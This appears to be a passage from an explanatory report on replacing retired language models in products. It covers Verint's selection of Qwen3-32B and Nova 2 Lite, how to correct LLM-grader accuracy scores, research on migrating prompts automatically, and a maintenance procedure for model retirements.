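Verint's software helps call-center staff answer customers' questions from a company's documents. It handles about 5.3 million chats a month in six regions of the world. When its model, Claude 3 Haiku, neared retirement, Verint needed a replacement that was at least as good, about as fast, not much more expensive and available in every region. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint chose one.

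Eleven models passed the company's checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost. The company then rejected two open models from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format that the software requires. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a similar problem, but adding examples of the right format to its prompt fixed it. The company rejected three more models because they weren't clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, and another because it was too slow.

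The researchers counted "I don't know" separately from wrong answers because a call-center worker can recover from it more easily than from a wrong answer. They also searched the answers for stock phrases, such as "according to", that the company doesn't want its customers to read. Qwen3-32B broke the style rules in 7.5% of answers to Verint's own questions with its reasoning mode on and in 2.1% with it off, so the researchers left it off.

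Accuracy was harder to measure because people couldn't grade every answer from every model. The researchers instead had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compare the answers with the source documents. Three people graded a sample of the answers by hand to check how good the automatic grader was.

On Verint's questions, the grader accepted 37 of 40 right answers, but also 5 of 14 wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, it accepted 52 of 58 right answers and none of the 8 wrong ones. Because the samples were small, the researchers moved each rate slightly toward 0.5 by adding one imaginary accepted answer and one imaginary rejected answer. For Verint's questions, the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, became (5 + 1)/(14 + 2) = 0.375.

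These rates let a tester correct the grader's score. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the grader accepts. If a share c of a model's answers is right, the grader should accept:

observed = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR

Solving for c gives:

c = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of a model's answers. With the HotpotQA rates of 0.883 and 0.100, c is 0.700/0.783, so about 89% of the answers are right. Most of the grader's errors there are right answers that it rejects. With the rates for Verint's questions, 0.905 and 0.375, c is 0.425/0.530, or about 80%. This matches the observed score because, at that score, the grader wrongly accepts about as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

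The correction is only as accurate as the rates it uses. Based on 14 wrong answers, the 90% interval for the false-positive rate on Verint's questions runs from 0.191 to 0.577. With those two values, the formula gives 85% and 68%. A company can narrow this range by having people grade more wrong answers, although these are harder to find when the model is good.

The formula also widens the gap between models. On Verint's questions, the grader accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 73.5% of those from Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a gap of 8.4 points. Dividing by 0.530 gives a corrected gap of about 16 points. Casey and colleagues used a different calculation, which assumes that each answer has a 50% chance of being right before the grader sees it. This keeps the models in the same order but pulls their scores toward 50%. It puts Qwen3-32B at 60.8%, compared with about 84% under the formula above,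 and shrinks the gap to 4.9 points. Their estimates are therefore useful for ranking the models but too low as a measure of how often each one is right.

Both calculations assume that the grader treats all models alike. A Claude grader might favor answers from other Claude models. The old model was a Claude model and most of the replacements weren't, so such a bias would have made the replacements look worse than they were.

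Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement and Nova 2 Lite for work involving files. Both scored above Claude 3 Haiku on both sets of questions. Qwen3-32B was also cheaper and faster, and the only finalist available in all the regions, partly because Verint could host it itself.

### A case where the old prompt was good enough

The researchers then tried to improve the prompt for the new models and reported the results for Nova 2 Lite. They wrote two versions by hand using the provider's guide, got one from an Amazon tool that rewrites prompts, and made two with MIPROv2.

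The MIPROv2 prompts raised the estimated accuracy on Verint's own questions by 8.0 and 6.6 points. However, the model also said "I don't know" in 7.5% and 6.4% of cases, up from 2.1%, and accuracy on HotpotQA fell slightly. Amazon's tool lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 3.3 points. Putting the key instructions in capital letters seemed to help a little on both sets, but the gains could be due to chance. Casey and colleagues concluded that none of the new prompts was clearly better than the one written for Claude 3 Haiku.

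Verint's tests didn't show that the transfer gap was zero. A longer search might have found a better prompt, and the small test sets could have missed an improvement of a few points. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that every new model needs a new prompt. Verint's prompt is mainly an instruction to answer only from the documents and a description of the required format. If the earlier hypothesis about portable prompts is right, this kind of information about the task should carry over to new models. Tursio's short prompts, by contrast, didn't fully specify what the company meant, and the newer models interpreted them differently.

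### Migrating a prompt automatically

A company that needs a new prompt could have a program adapt the old one. Davari, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied this for a move from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o in *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation*. They point out that many prompt optimizers learn only from failures, so a rewrite can delete a sentence that correct answers depended on, which they call instruction loss.

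Their method, TRAS, also uses the correct answers. It has a language model judge which parts of the prompt helped produce them, then tells the rewriter to keep those parts. Since a single critique may be poor advice, TRAS collects several and merges them into one set of instructions.

The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o on five tasks, averaged over five runs. The default prompt briefly describes the task. An optimizer had tuned the old prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo. The ordinary optimizer, PromptAgent, learns only from failures.

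| Task | Default prompt | Old prompt | Default, then ordinary optimizer | Old, then ordinary optimizer | Old, then TRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging causes | 71.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| Naming shapes | 54.8% | 58.2% | 79.0% | 75.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading a table | 92.9% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Comparing biomedical sentences | 69.9% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 76.1% | 88.3% |
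| Deciding what a text implies | 79.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 87.5% |

An old tuned prompt can work better than a short default prompt but be a worse starting point for further tuning. Without further tuning, the old prompt beat the default on all five tasks, by 1.0 to 3.4 points. But on three tasks, the ordinary optimizer made the old prompt worse. On four tasks, the optimizer did better when it started from the default prompt, although only two of those differences were statistically significant.

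TRAS gave the best result on every task, but Davari and colleagues started it only from the old prompt, so nobody knows whether it would have done even better from the default. The test sets had 40 to 200 items, and OpenAI has retired or is retiring both models. Each migration took about 2,800 to 9,000 requests, which may be justified for one important prompt. But a company like Tursio, which makes an average of 33 model calls for each question, has many prompts to migrate.

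### A maintenance procedure

Long before a retirement notice arrives, the shop should keep its prompt and tests in its own files, because a provider may stop hosting them. OpenAI, for example, scheduled the end of both its hosted prompts and its testing service, Evals, for November 30, 2026. The shop should also put the model's name in one setting instead of scattering it through the code. In Kim's sample, 26% of migrations required changing the name in three or more files. OpenAI now includes shutdown dates in the model list that programs can request, so the shop's software can check the date every day and alert an engineer months ahead.

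Next to each patch, the engineer should record the emails that made it necessary and the model that got them wrong. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend treating prompts as specifications, with a history of every version and new tests whenever the model changes. This is advice from consultants at Thoughtworks, not a measured result. It makes sense because patches go out of date, and an engineer who finds one without a history will probably leave it in place.

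Each test should be a single email with a known right answer, and the engineer should run it several times on the old model before the shutdown. Xu and Wu's reruns showed how often a single run misleads about which items have changed. If a model grades the replies, people should also grade a sample, including as many wrong replies as they can find, so that the shop can correct the score.

When a new model is available, the engineer can run at least three prompts on it: the old one, the old one without the sentences that corrected the old model's habits, and a short new one with only the policy and a description of a good reply. Verint's experience supports including the first, and PromptAgent's results support including the last. Before blaming a prompt, the engineer should check that the new model accepts the same settings and writes in a format the shop's software can read, since both Tursio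 and Verint had problems with this. The engineer can delete any corrective sentence that makes no difference on the new model.

The shop should then switch in stages, sending a small share of its emails to the new model and comparing the results before sending more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released changes that passed their internal tests but annoyed users within days. A gradual switch limits the damage only if the old model is still available, so the length of notice matters. With 60 days' notice, a company that can migrate in two weeks, as Tursio now does, has more than six weeks left for a gradual switch. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and a company that needed that long would have no time left to switch gradually.

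Finally, the shop needs a fallback. While both versions exist, it can send risky requests to the old one, though the signals for identifying those requests are unreliable. After the retirement, the fallback has to be a different model or a person. A second provider's model is useful only if the shop has also tested its prompt on that model. If no model responds, the software should pass the email to a member of staff and raise an alarm, but never send the customer a reply that looks like a decision.
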